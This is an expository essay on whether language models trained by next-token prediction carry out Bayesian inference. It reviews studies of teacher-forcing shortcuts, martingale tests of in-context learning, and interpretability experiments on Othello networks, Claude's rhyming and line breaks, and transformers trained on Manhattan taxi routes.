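During training, however, the model predicts each token from the true tokens before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. When it predicts 3, its input already includes 12, and only one connection leads onwards from 12. It can predict 41 from 3 and 9 from 41 in the same way, by looking up one connection without using the goal. The model soon learns this shortcut, after which the last three nodes have almost no loss left and can't help it learn to plan. Only the first node still requires tracing the whole path back from the goal,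 and tracing part of the way doesn't improve that prediction.

A model that uses the shortcut and guesses the first node predicts 80% of tokens correctly when given the true path so far. When it has to write the path itself, it chooses the right arm only 20% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that both a transformer and Mamba failed this way.

On the star graph, the log-loss argument is still right about which predictor is best, but training doesn't find that predictor. The model's first prediction is wrong before it has generated anything. A more common criticism of next-token prediction is that errors accumulate as a model generates text. If each token is right 99% of the time and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, a 100-token answer will be right only 37% of the time. That criticism assumes the model has learned to predict well from correct text, which it hasn't on the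 star graph.

Predicting several tokens at once removes the shortcut, because the model has to predict 3 without 12 in its input. Bachmann and Nagarajan give preliminary evidence that this works. Writing the path backwards also helps, since each step from the goal to the centre has only one possible continuation. A later proposal, the Belief State Transformer, also learns to predict earlier tokens from later ones. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) proposes inserting information about later parts of a text into earlier parts of the training data. These fixes suggest that the problem is what the model can use while it learns, and that ordinary next-token prediction can succeed if the text presents the steps in a helpful order.

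### Limits on computation

For some data, no practical training method would produce the Bayesian forecast. One example is a table in which each line gives a very large number followed by its two prime factors. The number determines the factors, so the best possible loss on them is zero, but nobody knows a practical way to factor an arbitrary number with thousands of digits on an ordinary computer. If each line gave the factors first, predicting their product would only take multiplication. A model could therefore predict the second table far better than the first, even though both contain the same information.

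Aswadi and colleagues note that the exact Bayesian forecast is typically intractable, even when the training process is known. The number of combinations of hidden causes can grow exponentially with the number of causes. Training can still find a good approximation, as it did for the prior-data fitted networks.

A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps before each forecast. Attention does a lot of work in parallel, but some calculations are hard to do that way. For example, if a text describes a long series of shuffles of five cups, a person would work out where each cup ended up by updating the arrangement after every shuffle. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers with limited numerical precision can compute only what a class of very shallow circuits can. Most complexity theorists believe such circuits can't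 track the cups through series of every length.

This bound is less restrictive for texts of ordinary length. A network could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so a thousand shuffles would take ten rounds, which could fit into a model with 96 layers. The theorem rules out a fixed network that works for all lengths, but it doesn't show that a large model must fail on a particular prompt. It also doesn't show whether training would produce a network that uses this method.

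Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the bound. After each shuffle, the model can write down the new arrangement, which becomes part of the prompt for the next forecast. Each forecast then needs only one update, and the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the written reasoning. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle do any calculation that an ordinary computer could do in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. Factoring a huge number would still be impractical if every known method needs too many steps.

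Reasoning step by step helps only if the steps are useful. Dalal and colleagues gave the swapping task to three general-purpose models, since superseded, and asked them to reason step by step. Their accuracy was only 6% to 9%, close to chance. When GPT-4o, one of the three, answered immediately, it favoured the right answer 21.4% of the time.

An ideal Bayesian would not change its forecast after writing out its reasoning, because the steps add no evidence to the prompt and it has already accounted for everything the prompt implies. So if written steps improve a model's answer, its immediate forecast can't have been exactly Bayesian.

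## Whether large language models update their predictions as Bayesians do

Nobody knows the prior of a large language model, so researchers usually can't calculate the Bayesian forecasts it should match. They can still test a rule that Bayesian forecasts follow under any prior, which is that a Bayesian who expects the next observations to raise a forecast should already have raised it.

### The martingale property

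Suppose a forecaster uses the add-one rule and has seen two heads and one tail. The forecast for heads is 3/5, or 60%. The forecaster now makes up the next flip by drawing from this forecast. There is a 60% chance that the made-up flip is heads, which raises the forecast to 4/6, and a 40% chance that it is tails, which lowers the forecast to 3/6. The average of the new forecasts is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

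the same as before. This is the martingale property: a forecast does not change on average when the forecaster adds data sampled from its own forecast. A forecaster who overreacts doesn't have it. If heads raised the forecast to 80% and tails lowered it to 40%, the average would be 64%, and the forecaster would have become more confident of heads without any evidence.

Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property. The average forecast after one more flip is the probability that the second of the next two flips is heads, or P(heads, heads) + P(tails, heads). The forecast before that flip is the probability that the first of the two is heads, or P(heads, heads) + P(heads, tails). Exchangeability makes P(tails, heads) equal to P(heads, tails), so the sums are equal. The same argument works for flips further ahead. A Bayesian who averages over coins is exchangeable whatever the prior,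 so a clear violation of the martingale property rules out all such priors.

### Tests on models up to GPT-4

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the example of a clinical trial to show why the martingale property matters in practice. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the other 50, to help decide whether to continue the trial. If the model lacks the martingale property, it can predict different chances of recovery for the 51st and the 100th patient, although nothing known distinguishes them.

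Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral, with 7 billion weights each, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the coin test, the prompt stated that the flips were independent and had the same unknown bias, then listed 50 results as ones and zeros. The true chance of a one was 30%, 50% or 70%. Each model continued the list 200 times, for either 25 or 100 flips. The researchers compared the proportion of ones in the first and second halves of the continuations, and checked whether a generated flip was more closely related to the flip right after it than to later ones. They then compared the results with the range they got from a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

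Most models stayed within that range over 25 flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but failures were more common over 100 flips. When Llama 2 and Mistral continued a list of 100 flips for another 1,000, their output drifted steadily towards ones.

The models did worse with numbers from a bell curve. After 100 numbers with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 failed within the next 50. The numbers GPT-3.5 generated varied too little, with a variance of 0.71. The prompt gave the variance as 1, and a Bayesian's forecast would have a variance slightly above 1 because the mean is uncertain. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up patient records that linked fever to a disease.

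Another test measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrinks as they see more flips. As in predictive Monte Carlo, the spread of the proportion of ones across continuations indicates how uncertain a model is about the coin. For a Bayesian with a uniform prior, the standard deviation of the posterior falls from about 0.094 after 25 flips of a fair coin to 0.049 after 100. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 was also too certain after few flips. A strong prior near the right answer could explain that early certainty, but it would also have kept the uncertainty low later.

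### Does a failed test rule out Bayesian inference?

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but they tested whether the models act like a Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable. A Bayesian who doubts that the data are exchangeable will also violate the martingale property.

Suppose a Bayesian has a list of fair coin flips but thinks there is a 0.1% chance at each position that the list switches permanently to ones, perhaps because the person typing it stopped recording real flips. The forecast probability of a one is 50.05% for the next flip, 51% for the 25th flip from now, 55% for the 100th and 82% for the 1,000th. These forecasts hardly drift over short continuations but drift badly over long ones, much as those of Llama 2 and Mistral did. The prompt did say that the flips were independent, but such statements are not guaranteed to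 be true in the web text that models learn from.

This defence could be made for any result, because some prior over texts will fit whatever a model does, as with the earlier lookup table over whole documents. Someone could test it by measuring how often lists of flips go wrong in the training text and predicting the drift from that. Without such a measurement, the coin results count against Bayesian inference about a fixed coin, but they don't show whether the model is a good Bayesian about text.

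Small errors also accumulate. With a 1% chance of error at each flip, 22% of 25-flip continuations would contain at least one error, as would 63% of 100-flip continuations. Falck and colleagues raise this problem, so they kept the continuations fairly short and discarded those with unusual averages. But most models passed the coin test over 25 flips, so the main evidence from coins comes from continuations long enough for small errors to matter. The bell-curve and uncertainty results are stronger in this respect because they come from continuations only half as long as the data.

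Instruction tuning may explain part of the result, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only models in the study that had it, and they generally did worst. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 failed some of the tests without it. Falck and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 lists of flips from coins with random biases. The model then came closer to satisfying the martingale property, but it still didn't pass every test. The models may therefore have failed partly because ordinary training text contains few clean lists of this kind.

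### The price of order sensitivity

Chlon and colleagues concede that the failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction on exchangeable data, but measured by log loss the failures are cheap. The earlier gaps of 0.020 and 0.011 bits per flip for two Qwen2.5 models already include the effects of order. They also prove that

average gap for one ordering = gap for the averaged forecast + cost of relying on one ordering,

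where the averaged forecast is the mean of the model's forecasts over all orderings of the same data. The last term is zero only if the order makes no difference.

Even a gap as small as 0.020 bits leaves room for visible order effects. Another of their inequalities shows that the forecasts for two random orderings of the same flips could still typically differ by up to 17 percentage points. The gap also adds up to 2 bits over 100 flips, so the Bayesian typically gives the whole sequence about four times the probability that the model gives it.

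How much sensitivity to order worsens the forecasts also depends on the task. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, averaging Qwen's forecasts over 16 orderings of the worked examples lowered the loss by only 0.003 bits. When the models answered factual questions from a set of text passages, averaging over different orders of the passages lowered the loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen and 0.014 for a Llama model of similar size. Chlon and colleagues measure this effect on real data, but in the clinical trial the model would be adding to its own made-up patients, so a slight drift could grow from one patient to the next.

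Making a language model's predictions more exchangeable can make them less accurate. In one experiment, researchers altered Qwen's position information so that every example in the prompt appeared to be in the same place. The variation between orderings of the examples fell by a factor of 21, but the loss rose by 0.029 bits, presumably because the model had never trained with such positions.

### Is the forecast closer to Bayes than to simpler rules?

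After 256 flips, any sensible method gives nearly the same forecast, so a forecast close to the Bayesian one is weak evidence that the model updates as Bayesians do. Chlon and colleagues therefore also compared Qwen's forecasts with the frequentist rule of forecasting the observed frequency. After four heads and no tails, this rule gives tails a probability of zero, while their Bayesian reference, which adds one half to each count, gives 10%.

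With four flips, the 7-billion-weight model was closer to the Bayesian reference than to the observed frequency by 0.134 bits. The difference was 0.007 bits with 16 flips and almost zero with 256. So the model doesn't just copy frequencies, but only the tests with few flips can show this. Even with four flips, the model was only 0.017 bits closer to the reference than to the add-one rule. The add-one rule is itself Bayesian, so the test can't distinguish averaging over coins from adding a small number to each count. The test also used forecasts averaged over orderings, which no single run of the model produces.

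A test with linear regression is more informative. The prompt listed pairs of numbers with a noisy linear relationship, and the model had to predict the second number of a new pair. Ordinary least squares, the standard frequentist method, finds the best-fitting line and forecasts as if that line were certainly right. A Bayesian also allows for uncertainty about the line, which makes the forecast wider, and by more for some inputs than for others. Qwen's forecast was closer to the Bayesian one than to the least-squares one in 95% of cases with four pairs and 86% with 16. The width of its forecasts also correlated with the width of the Bayesian ones, at 0.57 with four pairs and 0.74 with 16. Adding a constant to some counts wouldn't produce this pattern. But Qwen's forecasts still weren't close to the Bayesian ones, differing from them by 0.77 bits with four pairs and 0.47 bits with 16.

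Chlon and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. They ran the base version of Qwen on pairs of lists with different counts and copied a four-dimensional part of the activations at layer 24. This moved the forecast 88% of the way to the other list's forecast, while copying a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The copied information therefore affects the forecast, but because layer 24 is near the end of the network, that information may be the finished forecast rather than the counts behind it. A network that only counted flips would also pass this test.

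### Models that forget old flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about small open models. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from each model. Before any flips, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly helped the base models, most of which gave heads about 60% to 80% regardless of the stated bias. Listing actual flips worked better. Three flips improved the forecasts considerably, but even 100 didn't make them fully match the coin's bias.

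They then gave the models 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 25% of the time. A Bayesian who assumes a single coin would adapt slowly to the change. The models adapted faster, and Gupta and colleagues could fit their forecasts well with a formula that multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a number γ before adding each new flip. If γ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. If it is less than 1, older flips count for less, and the total weight of all past flips can never exceed 1 / (1 − γ). This table gives the fitted γ for the three models they tested both with and without instruction tuning, with the maximum total weight in brackets:

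| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) | 0.49 (2.0 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.88 (8.4 flips) | 0.47 (1.9 flips) |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.69 (3.2 flips) | 0.91 (11.2 flips) |

Gupta and colleagues call the discount on older flips "slight". They attribute the models' errors mainly to poor priors and consider the updating largely sound. That is hard to reconcile with a model whose forecast after 100 flips rests on the equivalent of two. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin might change, as this one did, would also give less weight to old flips, but would have to expect changes almost constantly to justify a γ of 0.31. Gupta and colleagues claim only that the models' forecasts behave in a roughly Bayesian way, and they explicitly do not claim that the models are Bayesian.

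This kind of forgetting also exposes a weakness of the martingale test. Suppose a forecaster starts with a count of one for each side and uses a γ of 0.5. After heads then tails, the forecast for heads is 37.5%, and after tails then heads it is 62.5%, so the forecaster is not exchangeable. But drawing a flip from the 37.5% forecast leads to a new forecast of 68.75% or 18.75%, and the average is

0.375 × 0.6875 + 0.625 × 0.1875 = 0.375.

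The forecaster satisfies the martingale property exactly but ignores nearly all the data. Falck and colleagues' uncertainty test could detect this, because a forecaster who forgets old flips doesn't become much more certain after seeing more flips. Forgetting might explain why Llama 2's uncertainty shrank too slowly, though Gupta and colleagues tested a later version of Llama.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found a different error in larger models. They showed seven instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, one coin flip per turn in a 100-turn conversation and asked for a prediction after each flip. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones distinguished the coins better but often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. Post-training may cause the larger models' error. An assistant that has learned to give the single best answer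 may put almost all its probability on the likelier side instead of forecasting the flip.

### Repeated answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the martingale property on multiple-choice questions because most people don't use language models to continue lists of coin flips. They asked an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to answer the same question repeatedly in one long list, and recorded the probability of each option at every step. On average, the probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled.

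Kim and colleagues point out that settling is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. For example, a model might give A or B at random as its first answer and then alternate between them. The average probability of A would be 50% at every step, but each answer would determine the next.

The accuracy figures cast doubt on their suggestion that the model has a coherent belief from the start and needs a few answers to reach it. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the model got 78% right when it answered directly but only 50% when it used the repeated answers. The loss disappeared when the prompt also included five answers that the model had given separately in the normal way. Without those five answers, the model seems to settle on something other than the belief behind its normal answers.

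Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned models to make their early probabilities match their later ones. This greatly reduced the drift, but less drift didn't always mean better-calibrated probabilities.

### Reasoning that entrenches the first opinion

A similar rule applies to written reasoning. A Bayesian who gives an answer a 70% probability, but can predict that further thought will raise it to 80%, should already give it 80%. This rule concerns one fixed question rather than a series of interchangeable observations, so a lack of exchangeability can't explain a violation.

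He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested it on six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The models reasoned about future events, controversial opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step. He and colleagues then fitted

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant,

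where M is the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian, M should be zero. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% will on average move up by 5 percentage points more than one that starts at 30%.

When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions, so the models tended to become more convinced of whatever they had favoured at first. M averaged 0.04 for future events and 0.10 for controversial opinions. Results were more mixed when two copies of a model debated each other.

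Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings can't easily explain this. If a rating is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, which pushes M below zero. Writing style is a more plausible explanation, since a model may write tentatively at first and firmly at the end, and a judge that reads only the text would count this as growing confidence. But on questions about future events, the set-ups with larger scores also produced less accurate forecasts, so the effect doesn't seem to be only stylistic.

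DeepSeek R1 was the only model in the study that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. All nine of its step-by-step scores were positive, but He and colleagues say they did not study such models systematically. All six models had also had some form of post-training, so the results provide little evidence about next-token prediction alone.

### Newer models

A non-exhaustive search found no martingale tests of the leading models of 2026. The closest study it found, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), compares models' stated beliefs with the ones Bayes' rule requires. One of its tests checks whether the stated probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, giving an event 60% and its opposite 50% is inconsistent, because a bettor who relied on those probabilities should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns 1 in total.

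For another test, Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with fictional classes of proteins. Each model received a prior over the classes, chose experiments, and updated its beliefs after each result, while a program calculated the correct posterior from the same results. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact posterior when it had a formula, and remained consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that had no formula.

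These models can evidently do Bayesian inference when the prompt supplies the prior and the model works through the calculation. Making Bayesian forecasts immediately, with a prior learned from the training text, is a different ability.

Fine-tuning can improve the immediate forecasts too. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. The model had to recommend one of three flights by inferring the user's preferences from earlier choices. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with the Bayesian recommendation about as often as expected by chance. It agreed 69% of the time after fine-tuning on the flights users preferred, and 84% after fine-tuning on the recommendations of a Bayesian program. When this last version disagreed with the program, it tended to favour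 the program's second choice over its third.

The Bayesian program's recommendations were sometimes wrong about what the user would choose, yet they were better training data for this purpose than the user's actual choices. One possible reason is that a user's choice can depend on preferences that earlier choices haven't revealed, so it is a noisy guide to the best guess at that point. A model needs many such examples to average out the noise, whereas the program's recommendation gives the best guess directly. Next-token prediction on ordinary text provides only noisy examples, because the text contains what somebody wrote next, not the forecast an ideal reader would have made.

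## What would show that a model carries out inference

A program could pass any test of its forecasts, including the martingale test, by looking up prompts in a table. The table would have one row for every possible prompt, giving the exact Bayesian forecast for the next token, which somebody had worked out beforehand. When the program ran, it would only find a row and print the forecast. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine, which stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation, to argue that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence.

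### How big the table would have to be

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table with one row for each 11-token prompt would need about 5 × 10⁵¹ rows, more than there are atoms in the Earth, so no language model contains one. A table is more realistic in small experiments. There are about 2.1 million sequences of up to 20 coin flips, and a network with a few million weights could store a forecast for each. Even if its forecasts matched Bayesian inference perfectly on those sequences, we would learn almost nothing about how the network produced them.

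Accurate predictions on sequences that were not in the training data are evidence against the model using a table of whole sequences, but it could still be using a smaller table. Up to 20 flips allow only 231 different counts of heads and tails, so a network that counted them could store a forecast for each. Its forecasts would be correct for every new sequence of 20 flips, but it would have no entry for a sequence of 200. Longer sequences, or the scrambled labels that Feder and Urbanke used, are therefore better tests than more sequences like those in training.

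New cases also have to be hard to predict without inference. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that always gives the seven columns equal probability predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

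### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that an information-processing system can be explained at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what a good solution is, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and the quantities it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical machinery. For a network trained on the bag with an 80% coin and a 20% coin, the problem is to forecast the next flip with the lowest expected log loss. One algorithm updates the odds after each flip. Another tracks the number of heads minus the number of tails and converts it into a forecast at the end. Either algorithm could run on many different sets of weights and chips.

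Bayesian models in psychology are usually theories at the computational level, meaning that they describe the best conclusion to draw from the evidence. A psychologist who fits one to people's guesses need not believe that neurons multiply probabilities. The lookup table is also Bayesian at this level because it solves the same problem equally well. It is therefore consistent with the weakest of the four claims about Bayesian inference, which concerns only a model's predictions, but it is a reason not to infer the algorithm from those predictions.

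### Gradient descent and copying

Some accounts of in-context learning leave out Bayes' rule altogether. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a transformer can carry out gradient descent in its activations while its own weights stay fixed. Suppose a prompt gives pairs of inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, and the model must predict the output for a new input x. If we fit a linear rule by gradient descent, starting from zero with step size η, the prediction after one step is

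η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

An attention layer without the softmax can compute exactly this sum, using the inputs as keys, the outputs as values and the new input as the query. More layers can take further steps of gradient descent. Small networks of this kind, trained on regression, made predictions that closely matched those of gradient descent.

This can be true at the algorithmic level while Bayes is true at the computational level, but only to the extent that the algorithm gives the Bayesian answer. In the earlier regression example, ridge regression, and therefore a Bayesian with a bell-curve prior, estimated the coefficient as 1.6 from one data point with input 1 and output 2. Gradient descent reaches the same estimate if its loss includes a suitable penalty for large coefficients, which plays the same role as the prior. With a step size of 0.5, it goes from 0 to 1, 1.375, 1.516 and 1.568, and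 keeps approaching 1.6. But a network with only enough layers for one step would stop at 1, and calling it Bayesian would be wrong because its estimate would be 0.6 too low.

The other well-known account is about copying. Suppose an unusual surname follows "Mrs" early in a story, and "Mrs" has just appeared again. One attention head has already added information about the previous token to each position. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses this information to find the surname that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises its probability. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads form during a short period of training in which in-context learning also improves sharply.

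On data from Markov chains, as in Gibson and colleagues' experiments, an induction head collects the evidence that a Bayesian uses when any chain is possible, even though it works by copying, which sounds even less like inference than gradient descent does. Gibson and colleagues also found a circuit for a memorised list of chains, which suits a Bayesian with a different prior. Finding an induction head therefore doesn't refute a Bayesian account, although it refutes the idea that the network goes through the possible chains one by one.

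### Inference worked out in advance

In amortised inference, as Ortega and colleagues described it, the hard work happens once, in advance. The add-one rule is a simple example. If every bias of a coin is equally common, the Bayesian forecast for heads after h heads and t tails is

∫ θ^(h+1) (1 − θ)^t dθ / ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^t dθ = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2).

A person could work out both integrals after every flip, or solve them once and from then on use the add-one rule on the right without considering θ. Training similarly gives a network the rule, but gradient descent finds it by trial and correction, without anyone solving the integrals.

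The lookup table is one extreme, with all the computation done before the prompt arrives. At the other extreme, a program could start from the prior for each prompt and weigh every possible coin. Trained networks are presumably somewhere between the two, so the question of whether they "really" infer may not have a yes-or-no answer. Researchers can still test for one difference from the table. Changing an entry in the table changes only one forecast, because the rows are independent. If a network first computes a hidden quantity and then uses it to make forecasts, changing that quantity should change many forecasts at once, each to what the new value implies.

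### Editing the board in an Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

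Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check for memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another network without any game that opened on one of the four possible first squares, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%. A table of move lists would have had nothing to offer for the missing quarter. (A table of boards might have had something, since different openings can lead to the same position.)

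They then trained a small neural network as a probe to predict the colour of each square from the activations. At the best layer, it misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe on a network with random weights. For the test that matters here, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, then ran the rest of the network. They compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

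In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can produce. The average number of errors was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The network can't have memorized the legal moves for these boards by storing them for each sequence of moves, because no legal sequence leads to them. It must have some way of working out legal moves from a board, even when that board can't occur in a game.

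Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same network, which encodes whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, whereas the linear probes Li and colleagues had used for black and white discs did badly. Adding one vector at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner in the network's representation, with 0.10 errors left on average. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and found that all seven learned very similar features of the board.

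Late in the game, the network seems to use a shortcut alongside the encoded board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues often found the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, though they had expected the network to work out the board first. A shortcut may be enough when few squares are empty and most of them are legal. Editing the board still worked in these late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use the board there too.

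### A network that has to infer which game it is in

In Othello, the moves completely determine the board, so the network needs to keep track of a hidden state but doesn't need probabilities. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) added uncertainty in *MetaOthello* by training one network on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move changes the colour of only the two outermost trapped discs. Many openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards, so the network has to infer which game is being played from the moves.

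Suppose the posterior probability of ordinary Othello is 70%, with five legal moves under its rules and four under the other rules. All legal moves were equally likely in the training games. A move legal in both games should get 0.70 / 5 + 0.30 / 4 = 21.5%, and a move legal only in ordinary Othello should get 14%.

Linear probes on the last four layers recovered the posterior to within about 10 percentage points, while probes on the first four layers did no better than a probe given only the list of moves. Chawla and colleagues traced the estimate to a few parts in the fourth and fifth layers and altered the output of those parts on openings that fitted both games. Before the intervention, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one game. Pushing the output one way raised this share to 68%, and pushing it the other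 way cut it to 1%. Altering a different attention head in the fifth layer in the same way had no effect.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a network trained on next-token prediction uses an estimate of what produced its data, but it is not a full test of Bayes' rule. The effect was much larger in one direction than in the other, and nobody set the posterior to, say, 30% and checked that the network gave each move the probability Bayes' rule gives for that value.

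The network treated a less similar pair of games differently. One was ordinary Othello, and in the other, players removed trapped discs from the board. By the tenth move, only about 19 in 20 million random games of the second kind would still fit ordinary Othello, so a Bayesian who saw a list of moves that fitted both games would be almost certain that it came from ordinary Othello. On such lists, the network had largely stopped computing the board for the less likely game. A probe for the ordinary board was right about 99% of squares, while a probe for the other board was right about only 67%.

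### Rhymes and line breaks in Claude

Editing experiments on large language models are harder to interpret, because nobody has a complete list of the hidden quantities in ordinary text. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green" instead, the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

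Planning is relevant to prediction because human poets often choose a rhyme before writing the line, and the choice affects all the words leading up to it. For someone predicting the poem word by word, the intended rhyme is a latent variable, and a guess at it makes the whole line easier to predict. The experiment shows that the model uses such guesses in its own writing and can represent more than one at a time, but it doesn't show that the strengths of the "rabbit" and "habit" features correspond to probabilities.

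The Anthropic study of line breaks, which provided Scott Alexander's example of a helix, also used Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict a line break in text with a fixed line width, the model must track the number of characters already in the line, the line width and the length of the next word, none of which is given in the text. The model encodes the character count as a position on a curve. Certain attention heads rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width, so that the two positions line up when the end of the line is near. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. When the researchers changed the encoded count, the model's prediction of a line break changed too.

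Line width would be a good test case for Bayesian inference. If a line has 47 characters and the next line starts with a six-letter word, the width must be at least 47 and at most 53, because a wider line would have had room for a space and the word. If another line has 51 characters, the range narrows to between 51 and 53. A Bayesian would narrow the range this way with every line. The study is mostly about counting and comparing, so it provides little evidence about how the model handles the remaining uncertainty.

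Anthropic had post-trained Claude 3.5 Haiku as an assistant, so neither result isolates the effect of next-token prediction. Next-token training is still the likelier source of the character counting, because keeping count helps predict ordinary text and doesn't obviously help please users. Next-token prediction was the only training for the Othello networks and for the base version of Qwen whose coin forecasts Chlon and colleagues altered.

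### Good routes from a bad map

The best-known evidence on the other side is the main experiment by Vafa, Chen and colleagues. They turned taxi rides on a Manhattan street map with 4,580 intersections into sequences that gave the start, the destination and a compass direction for each turn. They then trained transformers to predict the next direction. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest in various simulated traffic conditions, and a third from random routes. Nearly all their top predictions were legal turns. The transformer trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route on 97% of new trips.

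Two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, as in the later test by Teoh and colleagues. The networks often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. For the network trained on random wandering, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across much of the city. A few random errors can't explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with the same rate of random errors looked much more like Manhattan. When a program replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of the first network's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%.

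In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the network trained on random wandering and found an accurate map. They could identify nearly every intersection from the activations. They then edited the encoded position to place the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network chose the correct turn from the new position in most trials. A probe could also recover the next intersection for 89% of the legal turns they examined.

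Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to the network losing track of the taxi's position. The network has to encode thousands of intersections in a small part of the residual stream, so their signals overlap. On long trips, which were rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens, and the network may choose a turn that would be legal at a different intersection. These mistakes are not random, which might explain why they produced a stranger map than random errors did. In all 146 pairs of equivalent routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed Vafa and colleagues' test, the network encoded the correct intersection at the end of both routes.

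The network probably had problems besides losing its place, because strengthening the correct position after every move raised the share of successful trips with frequent hostile detours only from 63% to 72%. The reply also applies only to the network trained on random wandering, as the table shows. Its last column gives the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify from the activations at least 90% of the time, and the other figures come from Vafa and colleagues.

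| Training routes | Score for treating equivalent routes alike (maximum 1) | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Intersections identified reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The network that was best at finding the shortest route had one of the worst maps. Vafa and colleagues' own probe identified the network's current intersection correctly 91% of the time, but that figure is an average over all positions and comes from a different kind of probe. Shortest routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, so a network can predict them well without learning most of the map. The random routes also provided far more training data (4.7 billion tokens, compared with 120 million for the shortest routes), so variety may not be the only reason for the difference. But the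 routes with simulated traffic provided 1.7 billion tokens and still led to a poor map, which suggests that variety matters a lot.

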